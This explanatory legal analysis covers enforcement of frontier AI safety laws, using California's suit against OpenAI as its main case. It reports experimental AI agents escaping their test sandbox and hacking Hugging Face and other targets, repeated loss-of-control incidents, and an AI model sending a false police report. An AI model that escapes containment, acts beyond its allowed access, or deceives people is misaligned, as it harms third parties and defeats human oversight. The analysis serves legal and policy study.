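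The public does not know how many reports California has received since January 2026, or whether any led to an investigation. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about them every year. Those figures may understate how much employees report, because the duty applies only to covered employees' reports under SB 53. They would not have to include a tip from the billing engineer under section 1102.5.

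## Choosing the legal ground for a case

Once a state has evidence that a developer departed from its framework, it must decide which law to sue under. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General two possible claims, one for breaking the framework and one for making false statements about it. He can also use older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, or enforce an agreement the company made with his office. The choice determines what the state must prove and which defences the company can raise.

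### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls, over the Hugging Face hack and other incidents. He alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models could be destructive and deceptive, but deliberately removed or left out the protections it builds into its public models. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the hack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

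Bonta also says OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. He alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He accuses OpenAI of thwarting his subpoenas by refusing to give details of every incident it knew about.

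Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the violations.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI took all these steps after the attack, but the main allegations concern what it did before. Its only comment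 on the subpoenas was that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice, so the state can use it to pursue a breach of another statute. In his opening allegations, Bonta does not say whether the "internal policies" that OpenAI allegedly broke include its published framework. He also does not explain his choice of laws in the statements quoted in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

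### Breaking the framework

To win a case for breach of a framework, the Attorney General must prove that the defendant was a large frontier developer, that its framework contained a commitment covering the situation, and that the defendant did not keep that commitment. The Attorney General does not have to prove that the breach was intentional or harmed anyone. The severity of the breach affects only the size of the penalty.

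The company's defences mostly concern what the framework means. It can argue that the sentence was not a commitment, that its conditions were not met, or that the promise appeared in a different document that SB 53 does not make binding.

The Hugging Face hack shows why a serious failure may make a weak case that a company breached its framework. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI wrote that access to unreleased models is "subject to monitoring". If OpenAI was monitoring the models but missed the escape, it could argue that it had kept this promise. The state would need a more specific commitment, or evidence that the monitoring was not running. A company that publishes a framework change two weeks late may have endangered nobody, but its breach would be much easier to prove.

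The Attorney General cannot settle disputes like these in advance by writing regulations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts would have let him update the bill's definitions, but the legislature removed that power from the final version.

The Attorney General may also have little time to sue. California generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty set by statute, and SB 53 does not provide a longer period. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, so the deadline for a penalty case over the safeguards that the Midas Project alleged were missing could be early February 2027. It could be earlier if the breach began with internal use, or later if a court treats the breach as continuing.

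The Unfair Competition Law allows four years to file a case. California's Supreme Court held in *Cortez v. Purolator* (2000) that this period applies even when the claim relies on a breach of another law with a shorter deadline. If the state missed the deadline for SB 53's own penalty, it could therefore still use the breach in an unfair competition case.

### False statements and the good-faith exception

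To win a case under SB 53's ban on false statements, the state must prove that the company said something materially false or misleading about its risks or its compliance. The company can rely on the good-faith exception only if the statement was also reasonable.

In February 2026, after the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". If a court found that OpenAI had broken its framework, the state could argue that this statement was a second violation.

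OpenAI could reply that it was giving an honest opinion. The US Supreme Court considered a similar defence under securities law in *Omnicare* (2015) and held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. For example, a company might call its conduct lawful without disclosing that it never consulted a lawyer. The decision does not bind California courts interpreting SB 53, but they could sensibly treat expressions of confidence the same way.

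The exception would then depend on what OpenAI had checked before it made the statement. Minutes showing that its Safety Advisory Group had examined the disputed clause would help the company, while an unanswered email from an engineer who thought the safeguards were missing would hurt it. If OpenAI relied on its lawyers' advice to show that the statement was reasonable, it would probably have to disclose that advice. SB 53 does not specify who must prove good faith, but California courts usually place the burden on whoever claims an exception.

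### Unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and each type supports a separate claim. To prove that a practice was unlawful, the state must show that the company broke another law, such as SB 53. An advantage of suing this way is that the court can order the company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53 itself provides only for a civil penalty when a company breaks its framework.

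To prove a fraudulent practice, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to prove that the company knew the statements were false, that anyone believed them, or that anyone lost money. Bonta's allegation about assurances of constant oversight fits this claim well if he can identify the statements and show that the oversight did not match them. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 could also support the claim, but OpenAI might say that the two figures are counts of different things.

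The state has the better argument that it can punish honest and reasonable mistakes about AI safety under an older law, despite SB 53's good-faith exception. A company could argue that the legislature chose to tolerate such mistakes, and could cite *Cel-Tech* (1999), in which California's Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law cannot override another statute that clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim. But SB 53's exception limits only SB 53's own ban, and the statute's duties add to those in other laws.

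The test for an unfair practice is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm from a practice against its usefulness, while others ask whether the practice violates a policy found in another law. OpenAI could argue that it has to remove a model's filters to measure how well the model can hack, and that this testing makes the released product safer. That is a strong defence of removing the filters, but it does not justify using a flawed sandbox or failing to notice that the model had escaped.

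OpenAI could also argue that its competitors test models in similar ways. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. Common practice might persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing was not unfair, but it would not excuse misleading statements.

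In August, before Bonta sued, Alan Raul, president of the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that it would be a "stretch" to apply consumer protection law to an internal, noncommercial test that did not affect consumers directly. This broader objection has some force if the state relies only on the test. It is weaker against Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled customers about how it conducted such tests, because the state does not have to show that a customer was harmed.

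Private groups can sue under the same law but cannot collect civil penalties. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the developers have no reliable way to control their systems and no realistic plan to prevent further harm. It cites incidents at more than one company, including a false report that an Anthropic model allegedly sent to the Philadelphia police.

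Unlike the Attorney General, these groups must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 when it ruled that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to respond to an unfair practice. The breadth of their case may be a bigger obstacle. They argue that no frontier developer can control its models, and a judge may consider that a question for the legislature. A judge could decide a narrower claim, such as that one company failed to run a test it had promised, without deciding how dangerous frontier AI is.

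### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safety or health. Under California law, it must affect a community or a considerable number of people. The state must also prove that the defendant helped create the danger. The state does not have to prove that the defendant broke a promise, so this ground could be useful when a framework is vague or does not mention the conduct.

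In the leading California example, *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The court approved a fund to pay for removing the hazard. Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them without adequate safeguards.

But lead paint was already in many thousands of homes, whereas the Hugging Face hack reached five customer datasets. Bonta's public nuisance claim therefore depends heavily on the danger of future escapes. He argues in the complaint that a loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer or the internet. OpenAI can reply that a possible future attack is not an existing nuisance, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the hack. Raul also expected states to consider nuisance claims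 but doubted that this hack would be the best test of them.

Courts elsewhere have been wary of expanding nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids, partly because it did not want nuisance law to cover every harmful product. Bonta's claim, by contrast, concerns dangerous experiments that OpenAI ran itself, which are closer to a traditional nuisance than the sale of a lawful product is.

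OpenAI would have difficulty blaming its agents for the hack. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, connects the hack with AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. The law bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable care or that something else caused the damage.

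Other states can combine the same two kinds of claim without a frontier AI law. In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices and public nuisance over harm to consumers, and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable.

### Agreements with the state

A company may also have made promises directly to an attorney general. When OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta. The terms California and Delaware negotiated covered safety as well as money. For example, they preserved the power of a safety committee in OpenAI's nonprofit to halt a model's release.

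To enforce such an agreement, the state must show that it is binding and that the company broke a particular term. The company can argue that it complied with the term, that the term is too vague, or that the parties never meant the term to be enforceable in court. The power to halt a release would be useful if OpenAI ignored an order from the committee, but much less useful against an unsafe internal test, which involves no release.

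An agreement works best when the state negotiates it after finding a problem, because the terms can then specify the missing safeguard, the deadline and the records the company must keep. If the parties have a court enter the agreement as a judgment, the state can enforce it as a court order without arguing about whether it was a contract.

| Ground | What the state must prove | Is proof of harm necessary? | Main defences |
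|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: breach of framework | A commitment applied and the company did not follow it | No | The wording did not require the action; the document was not the framework |
| SB 53: false statement | A materially false or misleading statement on a covered subject | No | Good faith and reasonableness; the statement was true or immaterial |
| Unfair competition law | An unlawful or unfair practice, or statements likely to deceive | No | No underlying breach; the practice was justified; the statements were accurate |
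| Public nuisance | The company helped create a substantial, unreasonable interference with a public right | Yes, or a serious continuing danger | Too few people affected; the danger is speculative or has ended |
| Separate agreement | A binding term and a breach of it | Usually not, for an order to perform | The term is vague or not binding; the company complied |

The state can plead several of these grounds in one case, so the case does not have to depend entirely on its reading of one clause. But a combined case takes longer to prepare and gives the company more to contest, and if it settles, no court will have decided what the framework required.

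### Free speech objections

A developer could also challenge SB 53 itself. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak, and SB 53 requires them to publish frameworks and risk assessments. xAI has already raised this objection to AB 2013, a California law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj explains that xAI also claims the state is violating the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to disclose trade secrets, and that companies could use the same arguments against other transparency laws. Simpson notes in *xAI v. Bonta* that xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's AI Act, also on constitutional grounds.

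The trade secret argument is weaker against SB 53, because developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish. The free speech argument is more serious. Courts usually allow a state to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. But in 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California blocked parts of two state laws because it thought they probably forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. One law made online services assess whether they might expose children to harmful content, and the other made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

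A developer could make the same argument about catastrophic risk assessments, since experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. California's best answer is that the two earlier laws concerned companies' judgments about lawful expression, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets each developer choose its own thresholds and methods, so a company never has to endorse the state's view of the danger.

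The First Amendment objection applies mainly to the duty to publish. Running a promised safety test is conduct, and the First Amendment does not protect false commercial statements. But if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, it might also strike down the duty to comply with it, because the two are closely connected.

Lawsuits over a company's voluntary statements avoid this problem. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed an unfair competition suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. A developer's assurances about how it tests its models look similar, but a general prediction about AI risk may not.

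### Federal efforts to displace state laws

Congress could displace SB 53 by statute, but attempts to do so in 2025 failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and other attorneys general objected in a letter, described in his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), and Congress passed the bill without the ban.

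President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a few days before the defence bill's final passage. He ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, which it did in January 2026. The order suggests arguing that these laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules. It also directs the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including those that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures.

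An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a court. Its argument about interstate commerce is harder to make after *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales despite its large effects on farmers in other states. Like the pork law, SB 53 does not favour Californian companies over their competitors elsewhere. To argue that federal law preempts SB 53, the task force would have to identify a federal statute or valid regulation that conflicts with it.

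SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. A developer can raise the same constitutional arguments in its own defence without waiting for the task force. Even if those arguments fail, they could delay a first case under SB 53 by months or years.

General laws on unfair competition and nuisance are less exposed to federal preemption, because they apply to every business and predate frontier AI. If Congress displaced only AI-specific laws, Bonta could probably still argue that OpenAI deceived the public and created a nuisance. But he could no longer rely on a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful. A developer that broke its framework without misleading or endangering anyone might then face no state claim.

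## Setting penalties and remedies

California can recover at most $1 million per violation under SB 53. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, or roughly $1 million every 40 minutes. A developer's total penalty would depend on how many violations a court finds in the same facts, which no court has yet had to decide. A state that also wants a court order changing the company's conduct would usually have to seek it under an older law.

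### The maximum amounts

SB 53 makes each penalty depend on "the severity of the violation", but the California Legislature did not say how to measure severity. Nolan described the penalties as also depending on duration. Duration is not in the text, although a judge could reasonably treat a safeguard missing for a year as a more severe breach than one missing for a day. Company size is not in the text either, so the cap is the same for Google as for a developer that barely passes the revenue threshold.

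New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York's original Act was tougher, allowing $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones and letting the state's attorney general seek an injunction, as Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows. Governor Hochul negotiated the amounts down, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". According to Fisher Phillips, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul said at the signing ceremony that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough", but he called it a beginning. Penalties under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* go into one of the Attorney General's own funds, so they may help fund later cases.

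In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million for OpenAI and over $12 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The European Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, which the American states do not have to do. It must also consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice.

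California's Unfair Competition Law has the smallest penalty, at $2,500 per violation, but it could produce the largest total of any American penalty because courts have sometimes found hundreds of thousands of violations in one case. In his suit against OpenAI, Attorney General Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants.

### What counts as one violation

None of the three frontier AI laws defines what counts as one violation. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run three tests on every new frontier model before release. It releases two models on the same day without running any of the tests, then runs them 90 days later. The table shows the maximum penalty under five ways of counting, assuming all three laws are in force.

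| What counts as a violation | Number | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York or Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure to follow the framework | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Each model | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Each missed test | 6 | $6 million | $16 million |
| Each day | 90 | $90 million | $268 million |
| Each missed test on each day | 540 | $540 million | $1.6 billion |

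The last column assumes that every violation after the first is "subsequent", even if the state proves them all in one case. A developer could argue that the word covers only violations a developer commits after a court has penalized it once. If a court agreed, the maximum in New York and Illinois would be the same as in California. Neither the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) nor the Illinois Act settles which reading is correct.

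The state could add other violations to any of these totals. If the company left the missing test results out of both transparency reports, that might count as two more violations. If it announced that it had run every test, that would be another, unless the good-faith exception applied.

Counting violations by the day is the hardest method to defend from the text. Illinois legislators wrote a daily penalty elsewhere in the same Act, $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file its disclosure statement, but did not write one for frameworks. California's legislature also knew how to count by the day, since the Unfair Competition Law treats each day of a continuing breach of an injunction as a separate violation. A developer would probably defeat a daily count unless its framework promised something that had to happen every day, such as monitoring.

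At the other extreme, a developer might argue that SB 53 contains a single duty to follow the framework, so breaking any number of promises is one violation. OSHA lost a similar dispute over how to count violations in *Reich v. Arcadian* (1997). After an explosion at a fertilizer plant in Louisiana, the agency cited the company 87 times, once for each worker exposed to the danger. A federal appeals court allowed only one violation, because the duty OSHA relied on applied to the dangerous condition, not to each worker.

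A framework contains many separate promises, and a company can keep one while breaking another. SB 53 sets its penalty "per violation" and directs courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes, so the best reading seems to be that each missed test is a separate violation. But under that reading, a company that promised six specific tests would face six penalties for skipping them, while a company that promised "appropriate testing" might face one. A judge could reduce this unfairness by setting a lower penalty for each of the six. New York's new office can make rules, so it might also be able to publish guidance on counting violations before the first case.

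Courts have more experience counting violations under the Unfair Competition Law, but they have no single method. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court held that the number of violations depended on how many people heard the false statements, not how many statements each person heard. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. At the trial judge's rate of $1,250 for each violation of the unfair competition and false advertising laws, that total represents about 240,000 violations.

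The maximum penalty in the OpenAI suit depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the roughly 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation, the maximum for both defendants combined would be about $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents that, according to Xinhua, attacked Hugging Face, the maximum would be $3.5 million. But Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about its testing misled its customers. If he can show that 100,000 Californians saw those assurances, the maximum would be $500 million.

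A judge would not have to impose the maximum. In 2005 California's Supreme Court listed four considerations for deciding whether a penalty is unconstitutionally excessive: the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties under similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. The comparison with similar laws would help OpenAI resist a $500 million penalty, since the legislature chose $1 million for a violation of the law it wrote specifically for frontier AI.

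Congress could avoid some of this uncertainty by specifying that each day of a violation counts separately. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). If the bill covered the skipped tests in the example, the maximum penalty would be $22.5 million for one violation lasting 90 days, or $135 million for six such violations.

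### Whether the penalties would deter a breach

The economist Gary Becker published the standard model of deterrence in 1968. Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a commitment, and faces a probability *p* of a penalty *F*. Its expected penalty is *p* × *F*. If the company cares only about money, it will keep the commitment when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

*p* × *F* > *G*, or *F* > *G* / *p*

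Suppose, for illustration, that finishing a promised test would delay a release and cost the company $50 million, and that the chance of a penalty for skipping the test is 20 percent. For the expected penalty to exceed the cost of the delay, the penalty would have to be more than $50 million divided by 0.2, or $250 million.

That is 250 times SB 53's maximum for one violation. With the same 20 percent chance, a $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $200,000 to the company. Even if California counted each of the six missed tests in the earlier example as a separate violation, the expected penalty would be $1.2 million.

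Better detection would reduce the penalty needed to outweigh a $50 million gain, but a $1 million penalty would still be too small. If annual audits raised the chance of a penalty to 80 percent, the necessary penalty would fall to $62.5 million. Even if a penalty were certain, it would have to exceed $50 million.

The necessary $250 million penalty is large compared with the state penalties but not with the revenues of the biggest developers. It is about a week of OpenAI's 2025 revenue and between five and six hours of Alphabet's. The assumed gain of $50 million may also be too low for these companies. OpenAI took in that much every day and a half in 2025, so a two-week delay to a major model could plausibly cost it more, even though customers would keep paying for its existing models.

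The EU's maximum fine exceeds $250 million for any company with turnover above about $8.3 billion, so it would be high enough to deter OpenAI in this example if the Commission were willing to impose most of it. A developer with turnover of $2 billion would face a fine of at most $60 million, though a delay would probably also cost it less.

The assumed 20 percent chance may be too high. California had not announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, and the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The unit did start quickly, with the AI Office sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

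Becker's model leaves out several consequences that could deter a company even when the fine is small. Business customers may not want to buy from a developer after a court finds that it broke its safety promises. If one of the developer's AI models later hurts people, their lawyers could use that finding as evidence of carelessness, and the damages might be far larger than any penalty. Executives might lose their jobs or bonuses. Many employees also prefer to work for a company that obeys the law.

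The formula also leaves out several things that weaken deterrence. A fine may come years after the release, when the managers who skipped the test have left. Shareholders pay the fine, while those managers may have earned a bonus for releasing on time. A company that believes it is in a race to build the most powerful technology in history may value a month's lead at much more than that month's sales.

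The model also applies only when a company has calculated the gain from breaking a promise and decided to break it. Anthropic did not notice for 11 months that filters were missing from contractors' conversations, so the model does not fit that lapse. A penalty can still reduce such lapses by giving companies a reason to check their safeguards more often, but it should then be compared with the cost of checking. That cost may be much less than $50 million, so modest penalties could do more good here than against a deliberate breach.

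A developer that faced a $250 million penalty for every missed step would have a strong reason to promise fewer steps and to keep quiet when it found a mistake. Severity scaling helps because a court can reserve the highest amounts for companies that knew about a breach, profited from it or hid it, and set a low amount for one that discovered and reported its own failure.

### What the fines on BP achieved

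OSHA faced a similar problem with low penalty limits. In 2005 it could fine an employer at most $70,000 for a willful violation, meaning one committed knowingly or with plain indifference to the law. It reached a fine of about $21 million after the Texas City explosion only by counting 301 willful violations. OSHA normally groups similar violations into one citation, but under a policy dating from the 1980s, it can cite each instance separately in the worst cases, such as those involving deaths or a long history of violations.

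In the settlement, BP also agreed to correct the hazards, and had four years to finish. OSHA inspected the refinery again in 2009 and concluded that much of the work was not done. That October it proposed penalties of $87.4 million, then the largest in its history, for two groups of violations:

- OSHA cited BP for 270 failures to correct hazards covered by the 2005 settlement. The limit for failing to correct a hazard was $7,000 a day, and OSHA usually stops counting at 30 days, which gives $210,000 for each and $56.7 million in total.
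- It also found 439 new willful violations, mostly over pressure relief systems. At $70,000 each, these came to $30.7 million.

BP disputed the findings. In August 2010 it agreed to pay $50.6 million for the failures to correct hazards and to spend at least $500 million on safety at the refinery. In July 2012 it paid another $13 million to settle 409 of the 439 new citations. Separately, BP's American refining company had pleaded guilty to a felony under the Clean Air Act, and in 2009 a court fined it $50 million and sentenced it to three years' probation.

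These amounts were small for BP, which made a profit of about $22 billion in 2005. The first fine was roughly eight hours' profit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board put the losses from the explosion itself much higher, at more than $1.5 billion. Even losses that large were apparently not enough on their own to make BP carry out its safety program. Four years after the explosion, OSHA still found hundreds of uncorrected hazards, and by then four more workers had died in separate accidents at the refinery.

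The fines may have had some effect. BP said it spent more than $1 billion improving the refinery after the explosion, and nobody can know how much it would have spent without OSHA's pressure. The 2010 settlement was also probably larger because the first settlement had given OSHA a list of specific hazards and a deadline, so inspectors could check each item without having to prove the original violations again.

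State AI laws lack this second step. Under SB 53, a developer that pays a penalty for skipping a test and still doesn't run it faces no separate penalty for failing to correct the breach. The Attorney General would have to argue that the continuing failure is a new violation, or wait for the company to skip the test on its next model. New York and Illinois could at least seek up to $3 million for a second violation. A legislature could fix this with a daily penalty that starts only when a company misses a court's deadline for correcting a breach. The company would have fair warning, and the daily penalty would not apply to honest mistakes, for which large penalties seem harsh.

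### Injunctions and recalls

An injunction can remove the reason for breaking a commitment. Suppose a developer releases a model before finishing a test it committed to, and a court orders it to withdraw the model until the test is done. The developer then suffers the delay it was trying to avoid, when customers already depend on the model. Making the developer give up its profits has a similar effect. In the earlier example, if the developer loses the $50 million gain whenever the state catches it, the additional fine needed to deter it falls from $250 million to $200 million.

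SB 53 mentions injunctions only for employees who suffer retaliation, but California Attorney General Bonta can seek one under the Unfair Competition Law, as he is doing against OpenAI. He alleges that OpenAI and third parties have identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents since the Hugging Face hack, including some on foreign government health databases. If so, an order about future tests would protect the public more than a penalty for past tests.

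An effective order has to be specific. If a judge only tells a company to "follow your framework," the parties will have to argue at a later hearing about what the framework means. OpenAI said in August that it was building more isolated testing environments, restricting internet access more tightly and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua. A court could order OpenAI to take those steps by set dates and keep records of them. If OpenAI intentionally disobeyed, California could seek up to $6,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, and the judge could also hold the company in contempt.

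When New York amended its frontier AI law, it removed injunctions as a remedy. The state's attorney general can still seek one under an older statute, section 63(12) of the Executive Law, but only against repeated or persistent fraud or illegality, so one missed test might not be enough. In Illinois, the consumer fraud law allows injunctions against deceptive or unfair practices, which would apply more clearly to a company that misdescribed its testing than to one that quietly skipped a test.

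The European Commission can restrict or recall a model without going to court. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents by reminding developers that it could do so "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can also order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement (European Commission, 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*).

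A recall is a limited remedy. If a company has published a model's weights, people will keep their copies whatever the Commission orders. Taking a model off the market also does not stop its developer from using it internally, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use for work could do more harm than the breach, so regulators will probably threaten recalls more often than they order them.

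### Correction plans, monitors and executive certification

BP's two settlements with OSHA differed in how closely the agency could track corrections. The 2005 agreement required BP to fix hazards and hire outside experts, but OSHA discovered how much remained undone only when the deadline was near. The 2010 agreement required quarterly reports, regular meetings with OSHA, frequent inspections, and a liaison between OSHA and BP's boards in North America and London. An AI developer could agree to a similar plan, with a list of missing safeguards, a deadline for each, and a monthly report that includes the logs. Monthly reports would suit AI better than quarterly ones because a developer may release several models in a year.

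A monitor is an outside expert who watches the company carry out such a plan and reports to the regulator, a court or the company's board. BP appointed one for five years, on the advice of the Baker panel, to track its progress at all its US refineries. The appointment did not prevent the failures OSHA found at Texas City in 2009. A monitor can report delays but usually cannot order the company to do the work. The arrangement would be stronger if the plan set a penalty in advance for each missed deadline.

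A monitor overseeing an AI company would need access to unreleased models and the skill to understand the tests. As with audits, qualified people are scarce, and the company would be paying the person who checks it. But a monitor would normally check only the one or two commitments the company had broken, not the whole framework, so a small team could do the job.

Executive certification makes a named person responsible. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's allegations that it had broken an earlier privacy order. The settlement required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was following the required privacy program. A false certification could expose him to civil and criminal penalties. The case resembles a breach of a safety framework because Facebook had allegedly failed to do what it told a regulator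 it would do.

Shareholders pay a company's fines, but an executive who must personally certify compliance has a reason to ask whether the tests really happened. Signing can become routine, as it did at the Texas City refinery, where managers certified an outdated startup procedure every year. A certificate is more useful if the executive must list the evidence for each commitment and disclose known exceptions.

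None of the three state laws requires an executive to certify that the company follows its safety framework, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a company preparing for the Illinois audit might formally appoint a chief AI safety officer. That officer would be an obvious person to sign a certification if a law required one.

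| Law | Order to change conduct | Correction plan or monitor | Executive certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Only for retaliation against employees | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
| California: Unfair Competition Law | Yes | By agreement, or by court order if necessary to prevent further violations | By agreement; a court might order it on the same ground |
| New York: RAISE Act as amended | Not in the Act; older law covers repeated or persistent violations | Only by agreement | Only by agreement |
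| Illinois: SB 315 | Not in the Act; older law covers deceptive or unfair practices | Only by agreement, though annual audits provide some outside checking | Only by agreement |
| EU: AI Act | Yes, including withdrawal or recall | The Commission can make commitments offered by the company binding | Could be part of a binding commitment |

Many of these remedies depend on the company's agreement, so the state needs leverage. A developer that risks at most $6 million under SB 53 has little reason to accept a monitor inside its laboratories for three years. It has much more reason if the state has also sued under the Unfair Competition Law and could win an injunction or a nine-figure penalty. The Commission has a stronger starting position because it can accept a company's promises instead of fining it, and reopen the case if the company breaks them.

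## Keeping developers from weakening their frameworks

A developer that fears a penalty for missing a promised test can run its tests more reliably, or it can promise fewer of them. SB 53 allows both, because the company writes the rules it must follow and can rewrite them. Strict enforcement could therefore lead developers to weaken their safety frameworks.

### How strong the incentive is

SB 53's own penalties give a company little reason to promise less. Suppose a developer releases five models a year, promises a test before each release, and misses one test in 20 through honest mistakes. If the chance of a penalty for a missed test is 20 percent and the penalty is the maximum of $1 million, the promise costs the company, on average:

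5 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $1 million = $50,000 a year

That is too little to matter to a company with revenue above $500 million. But at the same odds, deterring a deliberate breach worth $50 million would take a penalty of $250 million. If courts imposed that amount for every missed test, the honest mistakes would cost $12.5 million a year, and the company would have a much stronger reason to delete the promise. A legislature that raises the penalties therefore also needs to provide leniency for honest mistakes.

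A specific promise can also delay a release, and an attorney general can quote it in an unfair competition suit, where the total penalty may be far above $1 million. Watchdogs can quote it too, as they did in the disputes over OpenAI's wording. But a detailed framework may help a company win cautious customers and recruit safety researchers.

A company can also weaken its safeguards without editing or violating its framework, if the framework already allows it. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

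### SB 53's rules on changes

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days (Mayer Brown, 2025). A developer that finds nothing to improve can leave the framework unchanged.

These rules reveal when a company weakens its framework but do not prevent it from doing so. Nobody outside the company has to approve the change, and the justification does not have to be good. "Our competitors do not run this test" would probably be enough. But if a company claimed that a test was obsolete, and emails showed that it had dropped the test to meet a release date, the state could sue over a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

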